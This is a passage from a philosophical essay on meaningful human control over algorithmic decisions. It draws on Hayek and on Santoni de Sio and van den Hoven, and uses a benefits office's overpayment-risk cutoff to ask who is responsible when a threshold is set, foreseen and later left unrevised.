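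But it can also fall outside that control without anyone behaving badly. In their military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the developers at the benefits office may know that a score of 8 means a 22% chance of an overpayment, but consider the cutoff the manager's responsibility. The manager may accept that responsibility but believe that 8 out of 10 means an 80% chance. Then nobody both understands the cutoff and takes responsibility for it.

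These conditions don't guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon for military advantage can satisfy both, but is plainly guilty. They also don't settle whose reasons a system should track. The manager might want a low cutoff to recover money, while a claimant might think avoiding needless home visits matters more.

### Hayek's case for not knowing

In *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek (1944) says that lawmakers should not know whom their laws will affect. He calls this ignorance the most important criterion of formal rules. He compares making such rules to putting up signposts instead of telling people which road to take. He argues that a government that can foresee exactly whom a measure will help has to choose between those people, so it can't be impartial.

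Suppose the manager sees the names before she sets the cutoff, and Mr Reed is an old rival. She might lower the cutoff to harm him, or leave it alone for fear of looking vindictive. Without the names, she can consider only how bad each kind of mistake would be. Knowing the names would give her more control over what happens to Mr Reed but make her decision worse.

In a 1964 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Hayek also writes that people can give a social order certain general characteristics only if they don't try to control its detail. On this view, the legislator influences the overall pattern by leaving particular cases alone.

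Hayek agrees with the foresight argument that the lawgiver doesn't decide what happens to a given person. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he says that "laws and not men rule" because the lawgiver doesn't know the particular cases and the judge has no choice in applying the law. He concludes that people who obey such laws are free, but not that the lawgiver's influence is meaningless.

The office's cutoff is probably not a rule of this kind. Hayek says that what the law requires of people should depend only on circumstances they know or can find out, so that they can plan. Drivers know which side of the road to use, but claimants rarely know their score or the cutoff. He also relies on rules binding the people who make them, but the manager may never claim benefits herself. He wants rules to last so long that nobody can tell whom they will favour, whereas the manager can rerun last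 month's claims in an afternoon and see whom a cutoff would favour. Hayek admits that his distinction becomes less clear as immediate, predictable effects become more important.

Officials may also know how a rule will affect a group without knowing any of its members. Once police chiefs had learned that a lower face-match threshold produced far more false matches for Black people than for White people, their choice of threshold was no longer neutral, even though they didn't know the names of the people it would affect. Hayek accepts rules that treat a group differently if most people both inside and outside the group favour them, but he calls it discrimination if only outsiders do. Under that test, the police would have to find out what Black people thought of the threshold.

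### Positions in between

Foreseeing the pattern might be enough to separate the official from the cleaner, even if knowing every case is too much to ask and often undesirable. The manager who predicts 1,200 extra inspections foresees the pattern, at least roughly. But suppose she doesn't know that 500 of them will go to people whose pay varies because they work irregular shifts. A reasonable test of whether a missing fact matters is if knowing it would have changed her decision, supposing her only aim were to weigh the two kinds of mistake fairly. Knowing about the shift workers may well have changed it, but knowing Mr Reed's name would not have. The Allegheny developers who tried higher and lower cutoffs for their variables may have known what each cutoff did to the model without knowing which kinds of family it would affect.

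Another candidate is the ability to see the results of a decision and revise it. A doctor often can't predict how a patient will respond to a drug, but starts with a low dose and adjusts it. The manager could likewise try a cutoff of 8 for three months and check the results. Changing the cutoff later is less help to people the inspectors have already visited. The manager would also need random inspections below the cutoff to learn what the office is missing.

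A manager who could find out but never looks is more to blame than one who can't find out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the time of an accident but is responsible for having chosen to drink. They also argue that pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, ignorance doesn't excuse a manager who never opens the monthly figures, but she has a better excuse if the software never produced them.

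Meaningful influence might instead require a person to choose among alternatives they understand. The official who compared simulations met this condition, but the manager who rolled a die did not. People who set weights by choosing between pairs of patients partly meet it, since they understand each pair better than the ranking their weights will produce. But whoever drew up the alternatives has already limited the choice.

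### A cutoff left alone while claimants change

Suppose the manager chose a cutoff of 8 after comparing the likely results of several cutoffs. She considered a missed overpayment 4 times as bad as a needless inspection, which gives a threshold of 20%. She then moves to another job, and nobody changes the cutoff. Two years later, a simpler claim form has reduced mistakes. The share of claims with an overpayment has fallen from 45% to 24% at score 10, from 30% to 14% at score 9, and from 22% to 10% at score 8. If there are still 100 claims a month at each score, the inspectors make the same 300 visits but find 48 overpayments instead of 97. By the manager's own standard, only the claims at score 10 are still worth inspecting.

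| What makes influence meaningful | When she set the cutoff | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Making a difference | She had it | She still has it, since another cutoff would have led to different inspections |
| Knowing the particular cases | She lacked it | She still lacks it |
| Foreseeing the pattern | She had it | She lacks it, because she predicted a different pattern |
| Being able to find out and revise | She had it | Her successor has it, if the office collects the figures and lets the successor change the cutoff |
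| Choosing among understood alternatives | She had it | Nobody has it until someone compares the cutoffs again |

The cutoff also fails the tracking condition, because the facts have changed and the system has not responded. Hayek valued rules that stay the same for long periods because people can plan around them. Claimants can't plan around a cutoff they have never seen, so his reason doesn't support leaving this one alone.

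The first manager could not have predicted the new form, but she could have expected some change, so it is fair to ask why she set no date for a review. Once her successor has the figures and the authority to act on them, leaving the cutoff at 8 becomes the successor's choice.

The first manager could have avoided much of the problem by setting a rule to inspect any claim with at least a 20% chance of an overpayment, instead of setting a fixed cutoff. If the office kept its estimates up to date, the cutoff would have risen from 8 to 10 without her having to change it. She would have known even less about which claims the inspectors would visit, but their visits would have stayed closer to what she wanted.
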